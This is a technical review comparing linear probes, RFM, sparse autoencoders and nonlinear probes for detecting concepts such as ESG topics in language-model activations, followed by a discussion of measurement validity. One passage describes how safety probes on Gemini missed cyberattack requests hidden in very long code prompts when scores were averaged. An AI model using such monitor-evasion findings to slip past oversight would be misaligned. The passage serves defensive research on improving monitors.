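RFM's accuracy depends heavily on the template. In the first version of the paper, the researchers tried six templates for governance with Gemma-4-31B-it, scoring each sentence by the mean of five RFM vectors. A short question asking whether the sentence discusses corporate governance gave 76.6% accuracy. A longer one that defined governance through examples such as board structures and ethics codes, and ended in "Answer:", gave 86.0%. Replacing "Answer:" with "Final answer:" lowered accuracy to 83.4%, and also replacing "discuss" with "address" lowered it to 80.2%.

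The smaller differences are weak evidence. A change of 2.6 points is 13 test sentences, and in the revised paper most effects of minor rewording are small enough to be due to chance. The finding that RFM does poorly when the template doesn't define the concept is more dependable. The short question did no better than giving the model the sentence with no template.

To rule out the template as an explanation, the researchers ran both methods with the same seven templates. RFM's accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points between templates, while the accuracy of a probe on the last token's activation varied by 3 to 5. A bad template can therefore widen RFM's disadvantage, but even with the same wording, the probe beat the first RFM vector in 20 of the 21 comparisons.

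Someone may still find a template that suits RFM much better. Hazenoot thought the right wording might lead to near-perfect separation. No finite search can rule this out, but to change the result, the template would have to help RFM more than it helps the probe, and only one of the 21 comparisons favoured RFM.

### Did the probe benefit from a better pooling method?

The researchers tested three kinds of token pooling for the probe and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy for each model and topic, but RFM used only the last token. This could have given the probe an unfair advantage, since a concept that appears in the middle of a sentence may be easier to detect from all the tokens than from the last one alone.

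On environmental sentences, the pooling method can't explain the probe's lead because the chosen probes all used the last token. On social sentences, choosing the pooling method raised the probe's average lead over the first RFM vector from 4.3 points with last-token pooling to 5.4. The last-token probe was still ahead with all four models, by 3.6 to 5.8 points.

The comparison across seven templates also used last-token pooling for the probe, so it controlled for both factors at once. Pooling contributes about a point on social sentences, but it doesn't explain the overall result.

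The researchers suggest that max pooling helps on the harder topics by preserving a few strong signals in the sentence. This is plausible for social topics, where max pooling raised the probe's average accuracy from 89.1% to 90.2%. Validation accuracy didn't always identify the best pooling method. With Gemma-4-31B-it, mean pooling had the highest validation accuracy on social sentences, but its test accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 90.4% for last-token pooling.

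### Learned layer weights and plain averages

The probe also had an extra training stage, in which logistic regression learned how much weight to give each layer, whereas RFM averaged its cosines equally.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a model has ten layers. Each layer's score has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the noise is independent across layers. In two of the layers, sentences about governance score 2 points higher on average than other sentences, and in the other eight there is no difference.

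| Method of combining the layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| One good layer alone | 0.92 |
| Plain average of all ten layers | 0.81 |
| Average of the two good layers | 0.98 |

The plain average does worse than a single good layer because it adds noise from eight useless layers. A trained aggregator can avoid this by giving those layers weights near zero. The scores of real layers are highly correlated, so the example shows how the drop in performance could arise but not how large it would be in a real model.

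In the study, averaging the cosines of RFM's top five vectors gave lower accuracy than using the first vector alone in nine of the twelve cases, and the average difference was 2.1 points. With Qwen-3-8B on environmental sentences, averaging reduced the AUC from 0.965 to 0.912. A trained aggregator could have given the other four vectors little or no weight if they didn't help.

The other four vectors sometimes help. On governance with Gemma-4-31B-it, the mean of all five had an AUC of 0.855, compared with 0.811 for the first vector alone, so the top eigenvector was not the direction that best separated the classes. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the first vector usually captures the concept and the others capture peripheral concepts, but they did not examine what the others respond to.

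The probe's results also suggest that combining layers well matters more on governance, the harder topic. In the first version of the paper, the best single layer came within one point of AUC of the full combination on environmental sentences, but was up to five points behind on governance. The probe's lead over the first RFM vector was also larger on governance, averaging 4.9 points of AUC compared with 1.3 on environmental sentences. This is only suggestive, since we can't tell from a comparison with the best single layer how a plain average of the probe's layers would have done.

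### Why did the two studies disagree?

The difference in layer aggregation could explain why these results differ from those of RFM's developers. Beaglehole and colleagues used the same trained aggregator for linear and RFM directions, and the two performed almost equally, with RFM slightly ahead on most benchmarks. In the ESG study, only the linear method had a trained aggregator, and it clearly performed better. We would expect both results if RFM's directions are about as good as linear ones but plain averaging makes its scores less accurate.

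This explanation is an inference from two studies that differ in many other ways. The developers mostly tested for hallucinations and harmful content, whereas the ESG study tested for the topic of a sentence. The developers also tuned RFM over more settings than linear regression, which may have favoured RFM. In the ESG study, the probe used the same ridge penalty for every model and layer, so tuning that setting doesn't explain its win. Plain averaging did little harm on environmental sentences with the two largest models, where RFM came within three sentences of the probe.

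In the developers' single-layer results, RFM's average F1 was slightly higher than linear regression's, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that RFM finds worse directions. But the developers extracted vectors from RFM's nonlinear predictor and also used it to score single layers, so this comparison isolates the directions less cleanly than the one with a shared aggregator.

A two-by-two experiment could settle the question by testing each way of finding directions with each way of weighting the layers, using the same sentences, the same template and the last token throughout. The ESG study provides two of the four results, shown here as average accuracy over all models and topics, though its probes did not all use the last token or RFM's template.

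| Source of directions | Plain average over layers | Learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | missing | 90.4% |
| RFM | 86.1% | missing |

To fill the upper-left cell, researchers would scale each layer's ridge weights to unit length, compute their cosine with each activation, and average the cosines over the layers. For the lower-right cell, they would train the probe's logistic regression on the RFM cosines from all layers, which would need to be out-of-fold scores, as they are for the probe.

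If layer weighting is the cause, RFM with learned weights should reach about 90%, and ridge regression with a plain average should fall to about 86%. If the directions are the cause, RFM should stay near 86% with learned weights, and ridge regression should stay near 90% without them. Both may contribute, or learned weights may help one method more than the other.

A full run of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model should take less than half an hour on an H100, because five-fold scoring requires five additional RFM fits per layer but no new activations. Researchers should repeat the experiment on several random splits, because the published accuracy differences are often uncertain by three points or more in either direction.

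### The researchers' own explanation

Hazenoot and colleagues explain the result differently. They argue that a probe only has to find a boundary between two groups of activations, while an RFM vector has to be strong enough to represent the concept by itself. For the same reason, they expect a poor template to harm RFM by weakening both the activations and the direction that RFM extracts from them.

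This explanation is incomplete, because a linear probe also scores a sentence along a direction, so a poor template should weaken both the probe's activations and its direction too. The argument works better if it is about how the layers are combined. A trained combination can build a good classifier from many weak directions, while a plain average needs most of the directions to be good. This could also be why the template affected RFM more than the probe, although nobody has tested that either.

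The researchers also suspect that their models were trained on too little ESG text to form clear directions for these topics, and that environmental topics were easier because they are more common in ordinary text. But TF-IDF, which doesn't use a language model, also separated environmental sentences better (AUC 0.954) than governance ones (0.894), so at least part of the difference must come from the sentences and their labels. Environmental sentences may have a more distinctive vocabulary.

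Some of the labels are disputable, which limits what we can conclude from any of these comparisons. In one sentence, a company calls itself "economically, socially and environmentally conscious". The annotators did not label the sentence as environmental, but RFM gave it a high score. The researchers think some of RFM's most confident errors may be labeling mistakes, and say experts would have to annotate the sentences again to find out. If the probe is better than RFM at learning an annotator's habits, new labels from other experts could reduce its lead.

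The study also covers only one kind of text, and the researchers trained both methods on a single split of each dataset. The labels record only whether a concept is present, so we can't infer from the probe's higher accuracy which method measures concept strength better. The researchers examined that separately by mixing sentences into paragraphs.

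## Do other nonlinear and feature-learning methods classify better than linear probes?

Besides RFM, alternatives to linear probes include sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels, and supervised probes with curved decision boundaries. When given one activation per text, these methods have mostly matched linear probes or beaten them by about a point. The large gains come from probes that learn which tokens of a long text to use.

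### Features learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few of them at a time. For an activation $h$, the strength of feature $j$ is

$$z_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

where $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Each feature also has a fixed direction, and the SAE approximates $h$ by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its $z_j$. One SAE for Gemma-2-9B has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active for an average token.

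Nobody chooses the features in advance. *What are They Thinking?* objects to SAEs for this reason, and also because each one needs more than a billion training examples and works for only one model. Anyone who wants to detect governance has to find a match among the features, and there are three common ways to do so:

- Read the short descriptions that another language model has written for the features.
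- Use labelled texts to find the single feature that best separates the classes.
- Train a probe on the features instead of on the activations. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, did this for relations between words, such as synonymy, and then kept the features with the largest probe weights, at most 1% of 32,768.

A single feature is a weighted sum of the activation's values, set to zero when the sum falls below a cutoff. It ranks texts above the cutoff exactly as a linear probe with the same weights would, and gives all texts below it the same score. A detector that uses one feature can therefore beat a linear probe only by having better weights. A probe on many features can be nonlinear, because each feature has its own cutoff.

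### A benchmark with 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with supervised methods on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It sampled 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote responses that included a given concept, and the Gemma model wrote ordinary responses without it. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. The test set also had hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept like river banks, a hard negative might discuss a bank that lends money.

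| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The top three methods don't differ significantly. The low score in the last row is mostly due to poor matching of features to concepts, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the AUC by 0.222. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic feature descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even the best-matching feature did slightly worse than the difference between two averages, which takes almost no compute.

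The SAEs fell further behind the linear probe when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. On layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe's F1 fell from .908 to .675, while the F1 of the SAE features chosen by description fell from .765 to .281.

Classifiers using word counts scored within 0.03 of the best methods, so the texts can largely be classified by vocabulary alone. Style may contribute too, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts but not the ordinary negatives. A detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's writing, but it would then misclassify the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote. The benchmark is good evidence that SAE features make poor ready-made detectors, but it provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to recognise from their words.

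Difference in means tied with the linear probe on average, though it scored 0.022 higher on layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.021 lower on layer 31. The probe had only 144 training texts from which to learn about noise, and what it learned may not have carried over to a test set with a new kind of negative example.

### Conditions chosen to favour autoencoders

SAEs might be more useful when labels are scarce or unreliable. If some SAE features already correspond to human concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to overfit than one that uses thousands of activation dimensions.

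*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. The main experiments used the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

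The researchers compared a toolkit of five ordinary methods with one that also included SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method in each toolkit with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, so the test results didn't influence the choice. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the toolkit slightly lowered the average test AUC.

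They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | Did SAE probes help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often did worse than logistic regression |

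Under label noise and distribution shift, validation data can't identify the best method, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A feature with a sensible description can still fail under distribution shift because it is narrower than the concept. In a task of detecting whether a text contains the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it responded to the English phrase and not at all to the French one.

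SAE features did have an advantage on sentences with doubtful labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On the corrected labels, a single SAE feature and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the sentences whose original labels seemed wrong. It therefore reproduced fewer of the annotators' apparent mistakes, though it must have been less accurate on the other sentences. This could be useful for the ESG sentences with disputable labels, but nobody has tested it there.

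SAEs also make it easier to see what a detector responds to. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find this flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens.

### Curved boundaries within one activation

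The five ordinary methods in that study included three nonlinear ones: a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), gradient-boosted decision trees, and a classifier that looks up the most similar training texts. Each method had ten settings to choose from. Logistic regression had the best test AUC more often than any other method. This count doesn't measure how large its lead was, but nonlinear boundaries gave no general benefit with about 1,000 examples or fewer.

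Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, gave nonlinear probes far more data. Their training set, WildGuardMix, has 86,800 texts labelled as harmful or harmless, many of them written to fool safety systems. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and extended the linear probe with higher powers:

$$s(h) = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{k=2}^{5} \sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\, (u_{k,r} \cdot h)^k$$

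The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. Each later term projects the activation onto a learned direction $u_{k,r}$, raises the result to the power $k$ and multiplies it by a learned weight. The researchers trained the linear probe first, froze it, and added one power at a time.

Squares are enough to solve the earlier example in which the label is $x_1x_2$, because

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2$$

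So the polynomial could detect combinations of properties that no linear probe can. On the WildGuardMix test set, the F1 scores in percent were as follows:

| Model | Linear probe | MLP | Polynomial | Gain of polynomial over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

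The researchers tuned the linear probe's penalty over six values, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The scores are averages over five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from having only 1,700 test prompts.

The polynomial probe's gain over the linear probe depends partly on the layer. These results come from the better of two layers per model, but the researchers also tested six layers of Llama-3.2-3B. Both probes had their best validation score on layer 12, where the linear probe's test score was 84.62 and the polynomial probe's was 84.78. The gain is therefore only 0.16 points on layer 12, compared with 1.24 on layer 16. The linear probe on layer 12 also beats the polynomial probe on layer 16.

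The polynomial's lead over the linear probe carried over to the test set better for some models than for others. For Qwen3-30B, the lead was 1.85 points on validation texts, which came from the same source as the training texts, but almost zero on the test set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the lead fell from 2.08 points in validation to 1.24 on the test set. For these two models, some of what the polynomial learned beyond the linear probe seems to have been specific to the training data. For Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-20b, the lead was larger on the test set than in validation.

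The polynomial also did well on other datasets. Without further training, it scored an F1 of 57.7 on ToxicChat, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe and 53.0 for a version of the MLP. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it scored 69.0, compared with 66.3 for the linear probe. The polynomial caught more harmful texts and raised fewer false alarms, so a better-placed threshold can't explain these gains.

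This is the strongest evidence for nonlinearity within one activation, but it comes only from layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B. On WildGuardMix, the linear probe had trailed the polynomial by 1.64 points at that layer and by only half as much at layer 32, so the polynomial's advantage on other datasets might also be smaller at layer 32. The researchers did not test the polynomials with small training sets, where they expect stronger regularisation would be needed.

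### Choosing which tokens count

All the probes in the previous comparison took activations averaged over tokens as input. Whether averaging hurts classification depends on how much of the text is about the concept.

Suppose a token about the concept scores 2 points higher than other tokens, and every token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $m$ of a text's $T$ tokens are about the concept, its average score rises by $2m/T$, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The average is therefore $2m/\sqrt{T}$ standard deviations higher than it would be if no tokens were about the concept.

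| Tokens in the text | Tokens about the concept | Lead | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 20 | 1.00 |

Averaging works better on long texts if the concept runs through them, but a short passage in a long text gets lost.

An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. In its simplest form it has two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\, (v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q \cdot h_u}}$$

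Each token's score is a weighted sum of its activation's components, with weights given by the vector $v$, and $q$ determines how much the token counts in the average. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the probe is equivalent to a linear probe on the mean activation. Otherwise, the probe is nonlinear overall, although each token's score is linear in its activation.

Kantamneni and colleagues used this probe to explain an earlier report that SAEs outperform ordinary probes. When all probes used last-token activations, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their share of wins rose to 19.6% when they could use each feature's highest value over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also include attention probes. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets. The counts are small, but they suggest that much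 of the SAEs' apparent advantage came from using more tokens.

The researchers also found that taking the maximum of each activation column worked poorly, whereas Hazenoot and colleagues found it best for social and governance sentences. The difference may be due to text length, since the ESG texts are single sentences and some of the researchers' prompts have 1,024 tokens. A maximum over more tokens is more likely to pick up an outlier.

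The test with the longest prompts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and single conversations, then tested them on prompts that hid a request in up to about a million tokens of code.

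Their attention probes first pass each token's activation through an MLP, then use several sets of $q$ and $v$. The rolling version computes the weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
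| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The overall error combines nine test sets and gives a false alarm on everyday prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack.

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, and differ only in how they combine the token scores. Keeping the highest score instead of averaging them reduces the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. Some tokens in the attacks already had high scores, but averaging them with the rest of the text hid this. Keeping the highest score also causes false alarms, because a long text has more chances for a harmless passage to score high. This probe raised false alarms on 75% of harmless conversations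 about security.

Ordinary attention fails on long prompts because its weights must sum to 1. Suppose ten tokens reveal an attack and each has $q \cdot h = 5$, while all other tokens have 0. The ten tokens get 60% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.16% in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on long prompts solved this but required 22 times the resources. Rolling attention came close to the same result when trained only on short prompts, because its short window keeps the rest of the text out of the average.

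Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and used validation data to select one. When they resampled these runs, the rolling attention probe beat both linear probes every time. They caution that many of their results have large error bars, and the top few designs were too close to rank.

We can't tell how much of the gain over linear probes comes from the MLP, because the main results include neither an attention probe without one nor an average-based probe with one. On short attacks, where dilution should matter less, misses fell only from 13.7% to 10.0% with attention. The MLP may therefore help somewhat, but much less than choosing the right tokens does.

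### When is nonlinearity worth adding?

A classifier that draws a curved boundary within one activation needs enough labels to learn which combinations of properties matter. Such classifiers beat linear probes by about a point or less with tens of thousands of labels, and usually not at all with a thousand. RFM's predictor also fits a curved boundary to one vector per layer, so its small lead in its developers' tests fits these results. The ESG study had 1,000 training sentences, which is few for any method of this kind.

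Learned token weights instead require the concept to occupy a small part of a long text, at a position not known beforehand. Single ESG sentences rarely meet this requirement, but a 200-page annual report with two paragraphs on board independence does. The simplest approach for such a report is to score each sentence with a linear probe and then decide how to combine the scores. An attention probe can learn how to combine them if it is trained on texts about as long as the reports or works in short windows.

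Neither condition guarantees a gain, and a weak baseline can create a false one. The SAE probes lost more than half of their wins once ordinary probes could use all the tokens, and the polynomial probe lost most of its lead on Llama-3.2-3B once both probes could use a better layer. A linear probe should therefore get the same tokens, choice of layers and amount of tuning before anyone credits a gain to nonlinearity.

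## What would a score need in order to measure concept strength?

All the comparisons so far test whether a method can distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. To measure the concept's strength, a score must also change with a quantity that we have defined, and it must not change with something else that tends to accompany that quantity, such as the number of keywords. Training on yes-or-no labels guarantees neither, however accurate the classifier is.

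### Confidence, share and intensity

A high governance score can reflect at least three quantities:

- Confidence is the probability that the text belongs to the "yes" class.
- Share is the fraction of the text that is about governance.
- Intensity is how strongly the relevant passage expresses the concept.

A text can be high on one of these quantities and low on another. A paragraph with one sentence on the audit committee and nine on copper prices certainly mentions governance, but only 10% of it is about governance. The sentence "The committee will look into it" is either entirely about governance or not about it at all, depending on the committee, so our confidence should be low in either case. Intensity is easiest to see with toxicity. A mild insult and a violent threat can each fill a whole message and be clearly toxic, but the threat is worse. Intensity is harder to define for a topic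 such as governance. It might mean the level of detail or the importance of the decision described.

Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that an RFM score can be interpreted both as how active a concept is in a sentence and as how confident the model is. These interpretations conflict whenever a text mentions a concept briefly but unmistakably. For social topics, they add to the ambiguity by using an RFM prompt template about how much social content the text has, while the training labels record only whether it has any.

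### Why yes-or-no labels don't guarantee degree

Suppose annotators answer "yes" whenever a paragraph mentions governance. They will always label both a paragraph with one governance sentence and a paragraph with ten "yes", so an ideal classifier gives both a probability of 1. A real classifier may score the first paragraph lower because its governance content is harder to recognise. But then the relation between the score and the share of the paragraph about governance comes from imperfect detection, and it could weaken as the classifier improves.

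A classifier's score also depends on the other texts in the collection. Let $x$ be the projection of a text's activation onto a concept vector. Suppose that $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 for texts without governance and mean 1 for texts with it, that both classes have the standard deviation $\sigma$, and that they are equally common. The log-odds that a text is about governance are

$$\frac{x^2 - (x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{x - 0.5}{\sigma^2}$$

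A text at $x = 0.75$ has log-odds of 1 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and of 4 if it is 0.25. The probability rises from 0.73 to 0.98, even though the text and its position along the concept vector are the same. The standard deviation may be smaller simply because the texts in the second collection are more alike, for example if they all come from banks.

The concept's frequency also matters. If governance is as rare as in the ESG dataset, where 538 of 2,000 sentences have the label, the log-odds fall by $\ln(1462/538) \approx 1$. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same text then has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.50.

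Calibration doesn't solve this, because all three probabilities can be perfectly calibrated. Among texts that resemble this one, 73% have the label in the first collection, 98% in the second and 50% in the third. Recalibrating an overconfident classifier brings its probabilities closer to the frequency of "yes" labels, not to the amount of governance in a text. A useless method that gives every ESG sentence a governance probability of 0.269 is also calibrated on that dataset.

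In these examples, the log-odds still rank texts correctly within each collection, but the ranking can fail if the classes have different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 for texts without governance and 0.25 for texts with it, a text at $x = 1$ has log-odds of 1.9, while a text at $x = 2$ has log-odds of −4.6. The text twice as far along the direction seems almost certain to lack governance, because governance texts in this collection rarely lie that far out. The output of the nonlinear predictor inside RFM can also fall as a text moves further along the direction.

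There is a reasonable argument that yes-or-no labels do carry some information about degree. Suppose annotators perceive an amount $d$ of governance with some random error and answer "yes" when it exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the errors follow a logistic distribution with scale $r$, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\tau)/r}}$$

and the log-odds are $(d-\tau)/r$, which rise in a straight line with the amount. Under this model, a good enough probability estimate would also measure degree.

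The argument works if annotators disagree because a sentence contains a borderline amount of governance, but not if they disagree about what "governance" means. It also requires enough disagreement to learn from. The three annotators of the governance dataset agreed on 87% of its sentences, and a unanimous "yes" shows that a sentence is above the threshold but not how far above. The share of annotators who said "yes" could serve as a graded label, but it measures agreement rather than concept strength.

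Similar problems affect training data that researchers create with instructions. Davarmanesh and colleagues consider prompts that tell a model to play someone who is afraid of snakes. The instruction should strongly affect the model's answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affect its answer to "What color is the sky?". Both prompts normally get the label 1. The researchers replaced this label with the amount of attention from a later token to the instruction, which varies between prompts and layers. This gives the training method a graded target, but attention is only a proxy for how active the concept is, and no human judged the prompts.

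### What a scale allows us to say

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished types of measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Three of them matter here, and they differ in what we can conclude from the numbers.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example | What we could say about governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Places in a race | Report A has more than report B |
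| Interval | Order and relative differences | Degrees Celsius | The increase this year was twice last year's |
| Ratio | All of these, with a true zero | Length | Report A has twice as much as report B |

The share of a text's sentences that are about governance is on a ratio scale, since zero means there are no such sentences and 40% is twice 20%. Human ratings of intensity are usually ordinal, so the difference between one and two stars may not equal the difference between four and five.

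An ordinal score is enough to find the reports with the most governance content, but not to compare averages, which is what researchers usually do when they study companies. Suppose company P has two sentences with log-odds of 5 and 0, and company Q has two with log-odds of 2. Log-odds and probabilities rank the four sentences identically, but P has the higher average log-odds (2.5 against 2), while Q has the higher average probability (0.88 against 0.75). Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply Stevens's rules, and many researchers average ordinal ratings anyway, but here an arbitrary choice of score determines which company ranks higher.

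None of the usual scores has a zero that means "no governance". Log-odds of zero mean "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A ridge score of zero is halfway between the labels −1 and 1. A projection of zero means the activation is perpendicular to the concept vector, but nothing in the training makes activations from texts without the concept perpendicular to it. We therefore can't say that a text with a score of 4 contains twice as much governance as one with a score of 2.

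### Cosines and stretched scores

Cosine similarity scores can have very different spreads in different models, even though cosine similarity removes the activation's length and keeps every score between −1 and 1. For environmental sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues report that the cosine with the first RFM vector has a standard deviation of 0.0189 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0052 in Qwen-3-14B. A difference of 0.01 is therefore about half a standard deviation for the first model and almost two for the second.

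Comparing scores between concepts is no safer. With Qwen-3-8B, the average cosine is 0.034 between the social test sentences and the social vector, and −0.046 between the governance test sentences and the governance vector. The difference is about 11 times the standard deviation of either score. But the two vectors are at different angles to whatever the activations have in common, so the difference doesn't show that the average social sentence has much more social content than the average governance sentence has governance content.

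The stretched scores in the researchers' charts come from min-max scaling, applied to each test set separately:

$$s' = 2\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} - 1$$

The lowest score becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1, so the two most extreme texts determine the scale for all the others. If the raw scores run from −0.02 to 0.02, a text with a raw score of 0.01 gets a scaled score of 0.5. Adding a single text with a raw score of 0.06 lowers the first text's scaled score to −0.25.

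The same score can also mean different things for different topics. With the mean of five vectors from Gemma-4-31B-it, the threshold for "yes" on the stretched scale was 0.191 for environmental sentences and 0.385 for governance ones, so a score of 0.3 is a "yes" for environmental sentences but a "no" for governance ones. Anyone comparing years or companies should fix the scaling on one reference collection and apply it unchanged to the rest.

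### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to justify a measurement when there is no accepted standard to compare it with. They proposed spelling out how the construct should relate to other things, then testing many of those predictions. For example, an anxiety test should give higher scores before an exam than on holiday. If a prediction fails, the measure may be bad or the theory behind it may be wrong.

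Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They separate reliability, or whether repeated measurements agree, from several aspects of construct validity, three of which are especially useful for a governance score.

A measure has content validity if it covers the right subject matter, which is hard to establish for governance in the ESG data. Among the sentences labeled "yes" for governance, three of the five with the lowest RFM scores from Gemma-4-31B-it are about employees or company culture, including one on inclusion and equal pay. Many people would call these social topics. We can't say how much governance these sentences contain until someone decides whether such topics belong to it.

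A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as human ratings, and discriminant validity if it differs from measures of other things. A governance score that correlates at 0.6 with human ratings of governance but at 0.8 with text length would lack discriminant validity, even though 0.6 might look respectable by itself.

Researchers can also check whether a score predicts outcomes that the concept should affect. *LLM-Measure* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) projects activations onto a concept direction and validates the resulting measures in this way. Such a correlation is useful evidence, but another factor may explain it. For example, if large companies write longer reports and have more stable profits, a score that rises with report length could predict stable profits without measuring the concept.

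### What else could the direction follow?

A score could respond to keywords instead of the concept. Logistic regression on word counts separated governance sentences with an AUC of 0.894, so a method could do well on this dataset by responding to words such as "board" and "audit". A score that only counts such words would rise with the amount of governance in most natural texts, but it would fail on a text that describes board oversight in unusual language.

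A text's length can affect its score even when none of its tokens are about the concept. Suppose we score every token and keep the highest value, and the scores of irrelevant tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum is 1.5 for 10 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Longer reports would therefore seem to contain more of a concept such as governance just because they have more tokens.

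The topic of the surrounding text may also affect the score. If most governance sentences in the training data come from banks, the direction may track banking as well as governance.

Scores can also vary with the wording of the prompt template. Mean pooling seems less sensitive to the wording than last-token pooling, since the accuracy of mean-pooled probes varied by only 0.6 to 2.4 points across the seven governance templates that Hazenoot and colleagues tried. But two templates can give the same accuracy and still rank individual sentences quite differently. Scoring the same sentences with both templates and correlating the results would test reliability directly.

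### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising which words go with which labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Wang and colleagues, who use the method, describe how it works for individual words. Each distinct word gets a random label, drawn so that the labels are as common as in the real task, and keeps that label wherever it appears. A second probe then learns these labels from the same activations. Selectivity is the difference between the two held-out scores:

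$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real task} - \text{score on control task}$$

If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task, much of its success could come from memorising words. That explanation is much less plausible if the probe reaches only 55% on the control task.

This needs adapting for whole texts, because if every sentence is different, a probe can't use a random label memorised for one sentence to classify another. One could instead assign a random label to each company and use it for all that company's sentences. High accuracy on new sentences from the same companies would show that the probe can recognise companies. If governance labels also differ by company, the probe might then be classifying governance by recognising the company.

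Control tasks don't rule out confounding by keywords, because random labels break the link between keywords and labels. A governance probe that depends entirely on the word "board" could still have high selectivity.

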